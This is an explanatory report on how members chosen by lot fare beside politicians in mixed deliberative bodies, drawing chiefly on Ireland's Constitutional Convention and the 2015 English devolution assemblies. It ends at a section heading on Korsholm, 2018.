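# How lottery-selected members fare inside mixed bodies of officials and citizens

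## What a mixed body is and how its members' influence can be measured

A mixed body is an assembly, committee or court in which people drawn by lot (lottery members) deliberate or decide as one group with people who hold a seat because of their office or profession (official members). Official members may be politicians, judges, civil servants, company employees or appointed experts. The best-known recent example is Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014, in which citizens and members of parliament reviewed parts of the constitution together. Supporters of mixed bodies hope that lottery members will contribute something the officials lack, while sceptics suspect that the officials will get their way regardless. It is hard to tell who is right because influence is difficult to observe directly.

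Most recent mixed bodies are variations on the mini-public. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) defines a mini-public as a process in which organisers pick participants at random, and the participants learn about a topic, discuss it and together issue recommendations. Citizens' juries, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies all fit this definition. Mixed bodies include officials as members, whereas ordinary mini-publics exclude them or admit them only as witnesses.

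### How a civic lottery fills the seats

Organisers can almost never compel people to serve. If they could, they could fill *k* seats from a population of *n* people with a single draw, and everyone would have the same chance, *k*/*n*. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes what they do instead. They post letters to a large random sample, and recipients who are willing to serve join a pool. The organisers then draw members from that pool at random, subject to quotas that set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for each group. For example, *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a 100-seat assembly with exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Practitioners call the whole procedure a civic lottery.

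Few people answer the letters. Practitioners told Flanigan and colleagues that typically 2 to 5 per cent are willing to take part. In the OECD's database of mini-publics, which lacks the figure for about half its entries, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent, with nine cases in ten below 11 per cent. The organisers of a German assembly with 160 seats expected 3 per cent and therefore planned for 5,333 addresses, according to Bürgerrat's *How sortition works*. That would produce only enough volunteers to fill the seats, leaving a second draw no choice of members, so organisers who want their quotas to have any effect need to send many more letters.

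Refusals skew the pool of volunteers when some groups refuse more often than others. Suppose 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates are invited, and 10 per cent of the graduates accept but only 2 per cent of the non-graduates. The pool then holds 100 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and an even draw for 12 seats would on average give ten to graduates and two to non-graduates. A quota corrects this imbalance by reserving six seats for each group. Flanigan and colleagues add a finer correction by estimating each volunteer's probability *q* of accepting an invitation and making the chance of selection proportional to 1/*q*. In this example, a non-graduate in the pool gets five times the chance of a graduate, so the expected result is again six seats for each group. Under either method, the 20 non-graduates who volunteered may still differ from the 980 who did not.

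The Good Council, a privately funded Austrian assembly of 2024, shows how large that remaining difference can be. An heiress asked its members to decide how to give away 25 million euros, and the organisers invited 10,000 people to fill 50 seats. The members matched the population well on demographic traits. A study of the assembly, *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025), surveyed the members, the volunteers who were not selected and a separate sample of the population. It found that volunteers were more politically engaged and more in favour of redistribution than the population at large. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024), a larger Austrian experiment, found that volunteers also differed from the population in a personality trait called "locus of control", the degree to which people believe their own actions shape what happens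 to them.

Volunteers with an interest in politics may hold their own against an official better than the average citizen would, but they may also resemble the officials from the start. In Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which reserved no seats for particular groups, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members came more often from white-collar jobs and had more formal education, much as elected politicians do. If members like these agree with the officials beside them, it may not be because either group influenced the other.

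### Why organisers added officials

The modern case for seating politicians beside citizens comes largely from two Canadian assemblies that kept politicians out. In 2004 an assembly of 161 citizens met to review British Columbia's voting system, which in 1996 had given one party a majority of seats although its rival won more votes. Ontario followed in 2006 with an assembly of 104. The organisers screened out politicians and, as Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) point out in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, did not invite them to address the members. British Columbia's assembly voted 146 to 7 for a new system, by the ACE Project's count. Both provinces held referendums on the proposals, which needed 60 per cent of the vote and a majority in 60 per cent of constituencies to pass. British Columbia's proposal fell short with 57 per cent in 2005 and won 39 per cent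 at a second attempt in 2009, and Ontario's won 37 per cent in 2007, according to French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*.

Drawing on an earlier book about the assemblies, Farrell and colleagues write that no major party campaigned in the referendums and that the parties stayed "completely silent". In effect, they could defeat an awkward proposal by ignoring it. *The Quiet Referendum* (LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero, 2008) found that in Ontario the premier took no position, some ministers spoke for reform while others said nothing, and very few citizens knew the assembly existed. Excluding politicians also gave critics an argument, because the members had judged electoral systems without hearing from the parties that would have to compete under them.

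The parties' silence cannot have been the whole cause. British Columbia's parties were just as quiet in 2005, when 57 per cent of voters backed the change. LeDuc and colleagues report that prominent figures from both main parties in New Zealand campaigned openly against a new voting system in 1993, yet it passed with 53.9 per cent. British Columbia's proposal failed only because the two places had different rules for passing a referendum, and swapping those rules would have reversed both results. It is also unclear what a sympathetic government should have done. LeDuc and colleagues note that if Ontario's premier had endorsed the proposal, the government would have been open to the accusation that it had designed the assembly to reach that result.

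Still, the Canadian experience left a strong impression that a mini-public needs supporters in parliament. The Irish government gave politicians seats in its Convention as part of a compromise between the two coalition parties. According to Farrell and colleagues, this arguably lowered the risk that parliament would ignore the results. Harris, Farrell and Suiter (2023), in *Mixed-member deliberative forums*, add other possible benefits. Politicians who take part may lose some of their doubts about citizens' competence. They also know where a policy is likely to fail when it is carried out. Citizens may come to trust politicians more after working with them.

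Politicians are useful members of a mixed body because they can carry its proposals into parliament, but this also gives them leverage. They can decline to carry a proposal, and the lottery members know this while they are still discussing what to propose.

### The share of seats

Seat numbers reported by Harris and colleagues show that citizens are not a small, outnumbered group in the best-known mixed bodies, despite what the phrase "citizens among officials" suggests.

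| Body | Lottery members | Official members | Lottery members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turku citizens' panel, Finland, 2020 | 171 | 21 | 89% |
| Dublin assembly on local government, 2022 | 67 | 12 | 85% |
| Southampton assembly, England, 2015 | 23 | 6 | 79% |
| Brussels parliamentary committees of citizens and MPs, from 2021 | 3 per MP | 1 | 75% |
| Ireland's Constitutional Convention, 2012–2014 | 66 | 33 | 67% |

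The official members had too few seats in each of these bodies to win a joint vote on their own. Any extra influence they had came from talking more, knowing more, the standing of their office, or decisions made before the first meeting or after the last. Lottery members who hold a minority of seats can also lose every vote. Evidence about these minorities comes from fewer bodies, which resemble one another less. One is the plenary of the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation of 2021–2022, where citizens held about a quarter of the seats.

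### Domination, capture and persuasion

Domination occurs when official members speak more, or receive more weight from the others, than their share of seats would suggest. Capture occurs when lottery members' decisions come to follow what the officials or the convening organisation want, for reasons other than good arguments. Either can happen without the other. For example, a talkative councillor may fill half of every session and still lose the vote, while a ministry with no one in the room may get the report it wanted because it wrote the question and picked the speakers.

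Not all researchers use the words this way. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, uses "domination" to mean that a group's average opinion moves towards the views its more advantaged members held at the start. Such a shift does not show how much anyone talked or whether the advantaged members had the better case.

Capture is hard to identify because the officials may have the better case. Suppose a treasury official tells a group that the scheme it favours would cost twice what the members think, and they drop it. If the figure is right and the members looked at where it came from, the official has persuaded them, which is what official members are there to do. If they dropped the scheme because they assumed a treasury official must know best, they have deferred. The votes and the final report would be the same either way, but the two cases differ in whether the members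 could give the reason themselves, whether they heard anyone dispute it, and whether the same argument from a bus driver would have persuaded them.

A harder case arises when the official says, truthfully, that parliament will never pass the scheme. The remark is relevant if the members want results, but it concerns who holds power rather than whether the scheme is good. Harris and colleagues raise the underlying question of whether such a forum should produce recommendations that are ready to implement or broader and perhaps more inventive ones. Someone who wants recommendations that are ready to implement will see the official's remark as useful advice, while someone who wants broader ones will see it as the beginning of capture.

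The problem may well grow. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of the permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking region, argues that mini-publics become more attractive targets for the wealthy and powerful as they move closer to real decisions, and that only a few studies have examined this risk so far.

### Five measures of influence

The most direct way to measure influence is to count how often people speak. Observers record each contribution, whatever its length, and compare the officials' share of contributions with their share of seats. If a table of six lottery members and two politicians produces 40 contributions, 16 of them from the politicians, then the politicians hold 25 per cent of the seats but make 40 per cent of the contributions. On average, each politician speaks eight times and each lottery member four. In Ireland, note-takers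 ticked a sheet for every contribution, so a murmur of agreement counted as much as a long speech. Timing the speakers would fix that, but it still wouldn't show whom the members listened to. Harris and colleagues suspect that members may unconsciously give a politician's words extra weight because of the office. A politician who spoke only once, at the end, to say what the minister would accept would barely show up in the count. Counting could also overstate politicians' influence, since Siu presents evidence that gaps in skill and status do not lead to gaps in influence when a discussion is structured to put participants on an equal footing.

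Researchers can also ask the members. Farrell and colleagues asked the Irish members whether they agreed that "Some participants tended to dominate the discussion". Such answers reflect tone and manner, which a tally misses. But agreement doesn't show who dominated, so a domineering lottery member would get the same response as a domineering senator. Members also won't report deference they haven't noticed, and some would sincerely describe it as having learned a lot. Interviews reveal a little more. A few Irish members mentioned subtle attempts at influence, such as politicians guiding the note-taker on how to summarise the table's discussion.

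A third approach is to survey members before and after the body meets to see whether the lottery members moved towards the officials. If *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the lottery members' average views before and after, and *O*₀ is the officials' average view before, then (*L*₁ − *L*₀)/(*O*₀ − *L*₀) is the share of the gap that the lottery members closed. For example, lottery members who start at 4 on a ten-point scale and finish at 6 have closed half the gap to officials who started at 8. The figure means little when the initial gap was small, which is likely on some topics, given who volunteers. It also includes any movement that the expert briefings caused on their own. Only a comparison with similar groups that had no officials can separate the officials' influence from that of the briefings.

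Some of the movement in opinion is noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, deal with this by defining persuasion as change in the systematic part of a person's view, as distinct from measurement error, and by assigning people to discussion tables at random. Their definition covers change for both good and bad reasons, so researchers also have to look at the arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to members taking up well-reasoned arguments, a pattern that the standard measures of polarisation may miss.

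A body's votes and final texts are a fourth source of evidence. If the count separates lottery members from officials, it shows whether the officials were on the winning side and whether their votes were needed. But many bodies vote by secret ballot so that parties can't discipline their politicians and citizens don't have to vote in front of politicians. This also prevents researchers from seeing who voted with whom. Successive drafts, if someone kept them, can reveal more than the vote because they show which proposals grew vaguer and when, but they omit proposals that nobody dared to make.

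The remaining influence lies outside the discussion, in control of the agenda beforehand and in uptake, which is what a parliament, government or company does with the recommendations. Harris and colleagues list the points at which politicians can exert influence. Before the first meeting, these are the rules that establish the body, the choice of topic and experts, the recruitment of members and the money. Later, they are the decision rules, the official response and the speed with which anyone acts on it. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, likewise traces the remit, the experts and the way members validate their recommendations to decisions about governance. Much of this falls to the secretariat, the staff who set the timetable, prepare papers and draft texts. Citizen-only assemblies are open to the same influence. The book on the Canadian assemblies found no perceptible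 bias among the staff but, as French reports, expresses doubt that the experts who taught the members had no influence on them at all.

Inspecting the rules can show that officials had the means to steer a body, but not that they used them. Uptake is even harder to interpret. A government that adopts nine out of ten recommendations may have listened to its citizens, or it may have set the remit so narrowly that they could recommend only what it already intended to do. To distinguish the two, we need to know what the government would have done without the body. The best evidence is usually a manifesto or policy paper that it published before the first invitation letters went out.

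## Ireland's Constitutional Convention, 2012–2014

Few mixed bodies have left as much evidence about how citizens fared beside national politicians, because political scientists surveyed the Convention's members at most of its weekend meetings and note-takers counted who spoke. The Convention grew out of the 2011 general election, which followed the collapse of the Irish economy. Fine Gael had promised a citizens' assembly on the voting system. Labour, its smaller coalition partner after the election, had promised a convention of politicians, experts and citizens to draft a new constitution. As Saintraint and Suiter describe in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, the parties compromised on a mixed body with a long list of separate topics. One of them was same-sex marriage, which Labour supported and on which Fine Gael had no agreed position.

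### Seats, tables and ballots

The Convention had 100 members. A market research company drew 66 citizens at random, aiming to match the population in sex, age, region, education and social class. The 33 politicians were 29 members of the Irish parliament (the Oireachtas), in proportion to party strength, and four members of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Each party picked its own members. Fine Gael asked for volunteers, and its whip, who enforces party discipline, chose among them. Labour's members of parliament held a vote. The government appointed the chair, Tom Arnold, a former charity head.

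Members met in a hotel for a day and a half at a time. On Saturdays they heard academics and campaigners, then talked in private at small tables, each with a trained facilitator and a note-taker. The organisers kept roughly two citizens to each politician at every table and reshuffled the tables for each weekend. On Sunday mornings members decided by simple majority in a secret ballot.

The staff had more say over those ballots than the rules suggest. A 2017 note from the secretariat of the later Citizens' Assembly to its members describes the procedure. The Convention's academic and legal team drafted the ballot paper on Saturday night, and members could ask for changes on Sunday, but there was little time to make them. The chair then settled the wording by listening for "yes" or "no" from the floor, and called for a show of hands if he heard a "no". Two academics and two members counted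 the votes. The Convention published only percentages for the whole body, and the staff destroyed the ballot papers some months later. The citizens' votes can no longer be separated from the politicians' votes, so questionnaires are the only source on each group's opinions.

Parliament fixed the first eight topics in advance: same-sex marriage, the voting age, the president's term of office, the electoral system, votes for citizens abroad, blasphemy, the constitution's clause on women in the home, and women in politics. Members could add their own topics only after finishing these, and they chose parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights. The Convention on the Constitution's *Conclusions and final recommendations* (2014) acknowledges that members seemed to struggle most with the two topics they had chosen, with only a weekend for each.

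The government also settled some questions before the Convention could discuss them. It had decided to hold a referendum on abolishing the upper house of parliament, which voters rejected in October 2013. openDemocracy's *What can UK learn from Irish Constitutional Convention* notes that this major reform was missing from the Convention's agenda. The government had also cut the number of seats in the lower house, the Dáil, to 158 before the members could discuss how many there should be.

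### Who did the talking

Farrell and colleagues tested three hypotheses about the politicians, the first being that they dominated the proceedings. Over eight weekends, note-takers recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians. That is about 8.5 per citizen and 10.8 per politician, so a politician spoke on average roughly 27 per cent more often. The paper concludes that politicians spoke only slightly more than citizens, and gives the split as 61 to 39 per cent on a per capita basis. Those percentages are actually each group's share of all 916 contributions, unadjusted for group size. Politicians took somewhat more than their share of the talk, making about 12 of every 30 contributions when their third of the seats would predict ten.

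The count looks incomplete. It averages about 115 contributions a weekend, or little more than one per member, although even a murmur counted. People who sit round a table for hours say more than that. Either the note-takers missed most of the talk or only some of their sheets reached the researchers, and the missing contributions could widen the gap or close it.

In surveys at the end of each weekend, members disagreed in about 70 per cent of answers that some participants tended to dominate. Citizens agreed in 14 per cent of their answers and politicians in 9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement was 15 to 20 per cent on the two weekends about the electoral system and the one about parliamentary reform, and 6 to 12 per cent on the others. Politicians know most about elections and parliament, and have most to lose from changes there.

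Nine citizens gave interviews near the end, and most were positive. One man said of the politicians at his tables: "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up." But politicians were usually first to the microphone in the public sessions, and in the final feedback a small number of members complained that politicians dominated there. Confining the politicians' advantage to the public sessions may be the best thing the design achieved, since people worked out what they thought at the private tables.

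Members of a 2015 English experiment reported domination when politicians joined them. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the Irish members had far longer to get used to one another. One politician recalled a citizen standing up at the first meeting to ask that politicians not do all the talking, and members recalled kisses, hugs and tears on the last day. It is unclear how this warmth affected debate, since friendship can make people either more or less willing to contradict a senator.

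### Which politicians came

The second hypothesis concerned "entryism", joining a body in order to steer it from the inside. The agenda was public and the politicians largely selected themselves, so those with strong views on marriage or blasphemy had a reason to join. The researchers looked for signs of this in a survey of 2011 election candidates, which covered some of the Convention's politicians and many candidates who never joined. They used factor analysis, which condenses many related answers into a few underlying scores, to combine 19 questions into a single scale on which higher numbers are more conservative.

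The 13 Convention members in the survey averaged 4.23, which was more liberal than the average of 5.03 among the 69 elected politicians outside the Convention. This gap of 0.8 is small compared with the gap between the governing parties, as Fine Gael's candidates averaged 8.17 and Labour's 1.96. The p-value was 0.25, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four if the two groups did not really differ. Including substitutes lowered the members' average to 3.21 but the p-value only to 0.22.

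Substitution mattered more than the original selection. Members who could not attend were allowed to send someone else, and 52 members of parliament filled 29 seats, whereas 75 citizens filled 66. When the researchers compared the politicians who attended each weekend with those who did not, the attenders were more liberal, with a p-value of 0.058. This is the chance of seeing such a gap if there were no real difference, so it doesn't mean, as Farrell and colleagues claim, that one can be 94 per cent sure of the difference. The chance is low but not negligible, and their conclusion that the hypothesis is supported seems generous. The pattern is still plausible, because it could arise without any planning if politicians who cared about same-sex marriage kept that weekend free and indifferent ones sent a colleague.

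They propose choosing the politicians by lot as well. That would stop parties from picking enthusiasts, but politicians could still decline or stay away, as most citizens do when invited.

### Whether the politicians changed the results

The third hypothesis was that the politicians distorted the outcomes. On seven topics, enough members answered the same question on both Saturday morning and Sunday to show how opinion moved. Farrell and colleagues publish the results as percentages, which convert to small numbers of people.

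| Topic | Citizens for change, before | Politicians for change, before | All for change, before | All for change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral system | 17 of 24 | 3 of 7 | 20 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Blasphemy | 27 of 34 | 7 of 9 | 34 of 43 | 31 of 43 |
| Same-sex marriage | 34 of 45 | 6 of 6 | 40 of 51 | 45 of 51 |
| Voting age | 19 of 38 | 12 of 17 | 31 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Votes for emigrants | 29 of 38 | 7 of 7 | 36 of 45 | 37 of 45 |
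| Women in the home | 39 of 41 | 12 of 14 | 51 of 55 | 55 of 55 |
| Women in politics | 34 of 39 | 15 of 15 | 49 of 54 | 50 of 54 |

Farrell and colleagues find partial support for distortion in opinions on the electoral system. They write that opinion shifted from favouring reform to opposing it, which was the politicians' position. But in their table, 17 of the 31 respondents still favoured change at the end. Five people had turned against it and two had come to favour it, a net loss of three. They do not report whether the five were citizens or politicians. Only three politicians had favoured change at the start, so at least two of the five, and possibly all of them, were citizens.

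Blasphemy also lost three supporters, although the politicians and citizens had started with almost identical views on it. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved further, in the other direction. All 11 respondents who opposed it on the Saturday were citizens, and every politician who replied was in favour. By Sunday, seven of the 11 had changed their minds. Marriage would be the stronger case for distortion if movement towards the politicians' view were enough to show it. But the questionnaires can't show whether the politicians or the invited speakers moved people on either topic, because there was no comparison group without politicians.

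The Convention's decisions on the electoral system were also more complicated than a vote for or against reform. Ireland elects the Dáil by proportional representation with a single transferable vote (PR-STV). Voters rank candidates by name in constituencies with three to five seats, and votes that a candidate doesn't need or can't use pass to the voter's next choice. The main alternative was a mixed-member system like Germany's, with one vote for a local representative and another for a party.

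The Convention spent two weekends in 2013 on the system for electing TDs. The May and June votes were on different questions, though press reports make it look as if members changed their minds. In May, members chose which alternative to the existing system, PR-STV, to examine. According to The Journal's *System for electing TDs could be about to face a massive overhaul*, 69 per cent favoured the mixed-member system. Another 29 per cent favoured party lists and 3 per cent the British system. These figures already add up to a little over 100, so PR-STV was evidently not among the options. In June, members voted by 54 per cent to 45 to change the existing system in some way, then rejected the mixed-member system by 79 per cent to 20. Afterwards, 86 per cent wanted every constituency to have at least five seats.

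Politicians probably did not decide the main question. Even if all 33 of them voted against the mixed system, about 45 of the 66 citizens must have done so too. The politicians also disagreed among themselves. The Oireachtas' *Fourth Report of the Constitutional Convention on the Dáil Electoral System* (2014) records that, in the parliamentary debate that followed, government deputies argued for single-seat constituencies, while another deputy defended PR-STV and pointed out that most voters in a large 2011 survey had wanted to keep it. Voters had twice refused to abandon PR-STV in referendums, in 1959 and 1968, so the citizens did not need politicians to persuade them to keep it.

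Politicians at the tables argued from experience. One deputy recalled that when citizens criticised politicians for spending too much time on local favours, the politicians replied that they would stop if constituents stopped asking. But the members had also heard a lot from academics. The Irish Times' *Constitutional Convention strongly endorses principles of current electoral system* reports that one warned that independent candidates would struggle under the mixed system. Another speaker had rerun past elections under other rules and found that Fianna Fáil, which won 78 seats in 2007, would have won 142 under one of them. Evidence like that could turn a citizen against change without any persuasion from politicians.

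The other electoral recommendations fit less well with the idea that politicians had captured the process, because each would take something away from sitting politicians. Members voted by 59 per cent to make deputies give up their seats on becoming ministers, by 55 per cent to allow ministers from outside parliament, and by 83 per cent to let citizens propose laws or referendums by petition.

Farrell and colleagues also drew on a survey of all members after the Convention had finished, which 49 citizens and 31 members of parliament answered. They ran a regression on 503 answers from these 80 people. With age, sex and topic held constant, politicians were about nine percentage points more likely than citizens to favour a given change (p = 0.038). On the electoral system, politicians were roughly 14 points less likely to want change, although this estimate was uncertain (p = 0.064). Because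 the survey recorded opinions only at the end, it can't show that one group influenced the other. The same gap could have appeared if the politicians had said nothing, and there would be no gap if they had persuaded every citizen.

The voting age is a more likely case of politicians changing a result. Half the citizens in the weekend survey favoured lowering it, compared with 12 of 17 politicians, and the Convention approved the change by only 52 per cent to 47. This topic also showed the widest gap between the groups in the final regression, about 41 points, though again with considerable uncertainty. If the citizens really split evenly, the politicians' votes got the recommendation passed, and a perfectly fair discussion would not have prevented that.

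Farrell, Suiter and Harris belonged to the Convention's academic team, which recommended experts and drafted the ballot papers. Farrell was the Convention's research director and Suiter the deputy. At the June weekend Farrell set out the arguments for and against the mixed-member system. In *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, Courant (2021) observes that a small group of researchers wrote most of the studies of the Irish assemblies while helping to organise and promote the assemblies, and that they usually mention this only in a footnote. Courant, who had no role in running the assemblies, drew on 44 interviews and weeks of observation. To their credit, Farrell and colleagues published findings that reflect badly on the design. Still, they treat politicians as the only people in the room with the power to steer it. The people who wrote the ballot papers had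 at least as good an opportunity, though there is no evidence that they misused it.

### What became of the recommendations

The Convention made 38 recommendations. The government had promised to answer each report within four months, but it did not answer the August 2013 report on the electoral system until December 2014. It dealt with the last reports in January 2016, in the closing days of that parliament and, as the Irish Politics Forum put it, long past the agreed time.

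| Recommendation | Convention vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% for | Passed by referendum, May 2015 (62%) |
| Lower the minimum age for presidential candidates | 50% to 47% | Voters rejected it, May 2015 (73%) |
| Replace the blasphemy offence | 61% against keeping it | Referendum removed the offence, October 2018 (65%) |
| Rewrite the clause on women in the home | 88% for change | Voters rejected a new text, March 2024 (73.9%) |
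| Lower the voting age | 52% to 47% | Government promised a referendum for 2015 and held none |
| Presidential votes for citizens abroad | 78% for | Bill of 2019 lapsed in 2020 |
| At least five seats per constituency | 86% for | Government refused |
| Citizens' initiatives | 83% for | Government refused |
| Stronger economic, social and cultural rights | 85% for | Government proposed a committee, which had held no hearings by 2020 |

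Even the successes differed from what the members had asked for. On blasphemy, 53 per cent of members wanted to replace the offence with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and only 38 per cent wanted to remove it without a replacement, which is the option the government put to voters.

The clause on women in the home took longest. It commits the state to trying to ensure that mothers need not take paid work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The Convention voted to amend the clause rather than delete it, to make it gender-neutral and, by 62 per cent, to extend it to carers outside the home. In 2018 the government proposed deleting the clause, but it lacked a majority and a parliamentary committee delayed the plan. A citizens' assembly on gender equality then also recommended a replacement that supported care. The text put to referendum in March 2024 recognised care by family members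 for one another, which the state would "strive to support". This was narrower than what the Convention or the assembly had recommended. Nearly three quarters of voters rejected it, and on the same day 67.7 per cent rejected a second proposal, to widen the constitution's definition of the family beyond marriage.

Supporters of mixed bodies expect politicians to help recommendations through parliament. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, traced every proposal for constitutional change from the Convention and from the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, which had 99 citizens and no politicians. Two of the Convention's 20 proposals led to amendments, as did one of the assembly's eight, on abortion. The success rates are about the same, though the numbers are tiny and the topics differed. By 2020 the government had responded to nearly all of the Convention's proposals,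 but to only one of the assembly's eight.

Doyle and Walsh attribute little to who the Convention's members were, and argue that a proposal tended to succeed if there was already public pressure for it and it did not conflict with what the government wanted. Governments disliked untested constitutional wording, new spending and anything that took power away from the parliamentary majority. Same-sex marriage met both conditions, since Labour had campaigned for it and the amendment required little of the government. Fine Gael came to support it after the Convention, but Doyle and Walsh cannot tell whether the Convention changed minds or only gave them time to change. Their account fits one deputy's complaint in the 2014 debate that the government was accepting only what it had already planned to do. For instance, the coalition's programme already included an electoral commission, which the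 Convention recommended by 97 per cent.

The sharpest academic critic has been Eoin Carolan, a constitutional lawyer at University College Dublin. Equality by Lot's *Carolan* (2020) summarises his 2015 article on the Convention as a sceptical look at the usual claims for it. Doyle and Walsh cite the same article for its doubts about how much the public cared about several of the topics. After the abortion referendum, Carolan's *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (2018) discussed the commentators who were recommending the Irish model to other democracies. The vote on the presidential age supports the doubt about public interest. The members narrowly backed lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, the government put the proposal to a referendum, and 73 per cent of voters rejected it.

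Farrell and colleagues share part of this criticism. They found that the mixed design did little to change how the government set most of the agenda and chose what to do with the results. They also suspect that members may have developed a habit of agreeing to change over their 14 months together, since the members backed reform on almost everything.

### The Dublin assembly of 2022

Most later Irish assemblies left politicians out, but the Dublin Citizens' Assembly included 12 councillors from the city's four local authorities. They sat with 67 residents and a chair, Jim Gavin, a former manager of the Dublin football team. Parliament set up the assembly in 2022 to propose a directly elected mayor and a new structure of local government for Dublin. Participedia reports that the secretariat wrote to 14,000 random households and accepted any adult resident, registered to vote or not. The secretariat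 ran the recruitment itself because it was unhappy with the market research firms that earlier assemblies had used.

Farrell and colleagues had advised in 2019 against giving mixed bodies topics in which politicians have a personal stake. Councillors in the Dublin assembly helped decide what powers, staff and pay councillors should have. The assembly voted for a mayor's cabinet with a majority of elected councillors, secretarial support for every councillor, and a permanent citizens' assembly with randomly selected members. According to Bürgerrat's *Dubliners to decide on directly elected mayor*, 94 per cent agreed that councillors' salaries should be more like those of a full-time job.

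The twelve councillors' votes can't account for that result. If all 79 ordinary members voted, at least 62 of the 67 residents voted yes. After five meetings on how the city is run, residents may have concluded that part-time councillors can't do the job properly. They may also have grown fond of the twelve councillors they knew. A speaker quoted by Newsgroup said residents were surprised by how few powers councillors have, which suggests that the councillors conveyed their grievances well. The same speaker was impressed by the residents but thought that working-class people and people from disadvantaged areas were largely missing.

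No one appears to have published a count of who spoke at the Dublin assembly, or a survey of its members before and after, so the Convention's figures cannot be compared with Dublin's. Uptake was also slow. The assembly cast its last votes on 1 October 2022, and Gavin was still introducing its work to a parliamentary committee in November 2023 (Oireachtas, 2023).

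## Groups with and without politicians: England and Finland

The Irish surveys had no citizen-only control group. To create one, organisers include politicians in some groups but not others, brief all the groups in the same way, and compare how far citizens' views shift in each kind. If the average view moves from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale among citizens who sit with politicians, and from 4 to 5.5 among citizens on their own, the briefing and discussion account for 1.5 points and the politicians for the other 0.5. In general, the estimated effect of the politicians is (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀), where *M* and *C* are the average views of citizens in mixed and citizen-only groups, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

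Comparing groups with and without politicians isolates the politicians' effect only if the citizens in both were alike at the start, and the dependable way to achieve that is random assignment. A 2015 English project compared a mixed assembly with a citizen-only one, but the two were in different cities. A 2018 Finnish study randomly assigned participants to groups but put politicians in all of them. A 2020 Finnish study had both citizen-only groups and random assignment.

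### Sheffield and Southampton, 2015

Democracy Matters, an alliance of university researchers and civil society organisations, ran two assemblies on English devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to groups of local councils. In *Democracy Matters*, Flinders, Ghose and colleagues (2016) describe them as the first of their kind in the United Kingdom. According to the Local Government Association's *Case study*, Assembly North in Sheffield had 32 randomly selected citizens. Assembly South in Southampton had 23 citizens and 6 local councillors. Each met for two weekends in October and November 2015.

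The organisers of the Southampton assembly wanted 30 citizens and 15 councillors, and on the eve of the first weekend 31 citizens and 14 councillors had said they would come. Participedia reports that nine of the 14 councillors stayed away and that the organisers found one replacement at the last minute. By the second weekend, illness and another unexplained absence had cut the assembly to 20 citizens and four councillors. The citizens came from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, whose members had already agreed to answer surveys. So few responded that the organisers could balance the group by sex and political persuasion but not by age or ethnicity.

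At the end of each weekend, the organisers asked members whether anyone in their small group had dominated so much that others found it hard to contribute. After the first weekend, a third of the Southampton members said yes, which would be about ten people. Observers noticed that citizens often deferred to the councillor at their table when a hard question about local government came up. In *Pedagogy and Deliberative Democracy*, Prosser, Flinders and colleagues, who were part of the project team, are unsure whether this was domination or a sensible use of the person most likely to know the answer.

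The organisers report a significant drop in perceived domination after the second weekend. By then they had rearranged the groups, having seen which members tended to take over. The student facilitators had more practice, the citizens knew more and were more confident, and a third of the councillors no longer attended. These changes happened at once, so the survey can't show which of them mattered.

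Sheffield had no councillors to defer to, but its members seem to have looked for another authority. Prosser and colleagues noticed more requests for the academic director to explain things to the whole assembly, and they treat the academics as a second possible source of domination. They responded with interactive sessions to get the members talking again. A citizen-only group can therefore still have authority figures, and comparing it with a mixed group shows the effect of adding politicians when academics are already present.

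The Southampton votes show little sign that the councillors steered the result. Local council leaders had sent the government a devolution plan for Hampshire and the Isle of Wight that September. The members' top priority for a new regional body was integrating health and social care, which the plan left out, and their preferred structure was an elected assembly. But the councillors taking part may not have supported the plan, since their own councils had not yet ratified it.

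Members tied when asked whether they would vote for the plan itself, according to the Southern Policy Centre's *Assembly South report* (2016). If all 24 remaining members voted, the count was 12 to 12. The 20 citizens could then have split anywhere between 12–8 in favour and 12–8 against, depending on how the four councillors voted, so the councillors could have turned a clear majority of citizens either way into a tie.

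The comparison between the cities is weak as an experiment. Where people lived determined which assembly they joined. Politicians in the Sheffield region had already agreed a deal in principle with the Chancellor, whereas Hampshire had only a proposal. Prosser and colleagues describe one assembly as vibrant and assertive and the other as more relaxed and compliant. The lead facilitator directed the members in one assembly and stayed in the background in the other. One chair provoked the members so much that he opened the next day with an apology. Any of these could produce or hide a difference between the assemblies.

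Little depended on the outcome, either. *'Citizens' Assemblies' show that we can do politics differently in the UK* (Ghose, 2016) reports that members of both assemblies knew from the start that they had only a slim chance of affecting devolution in their area. Ghose ran the Electoral Reform Society, one of the partners in the project. A councillor has less reason to push for a result that nobody has to consider. The Southampton councillors still presented the assembly's recommendations when their councils discussed the plan, as supporters of mixed bodies hope members will.

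### Korsholm, 2018

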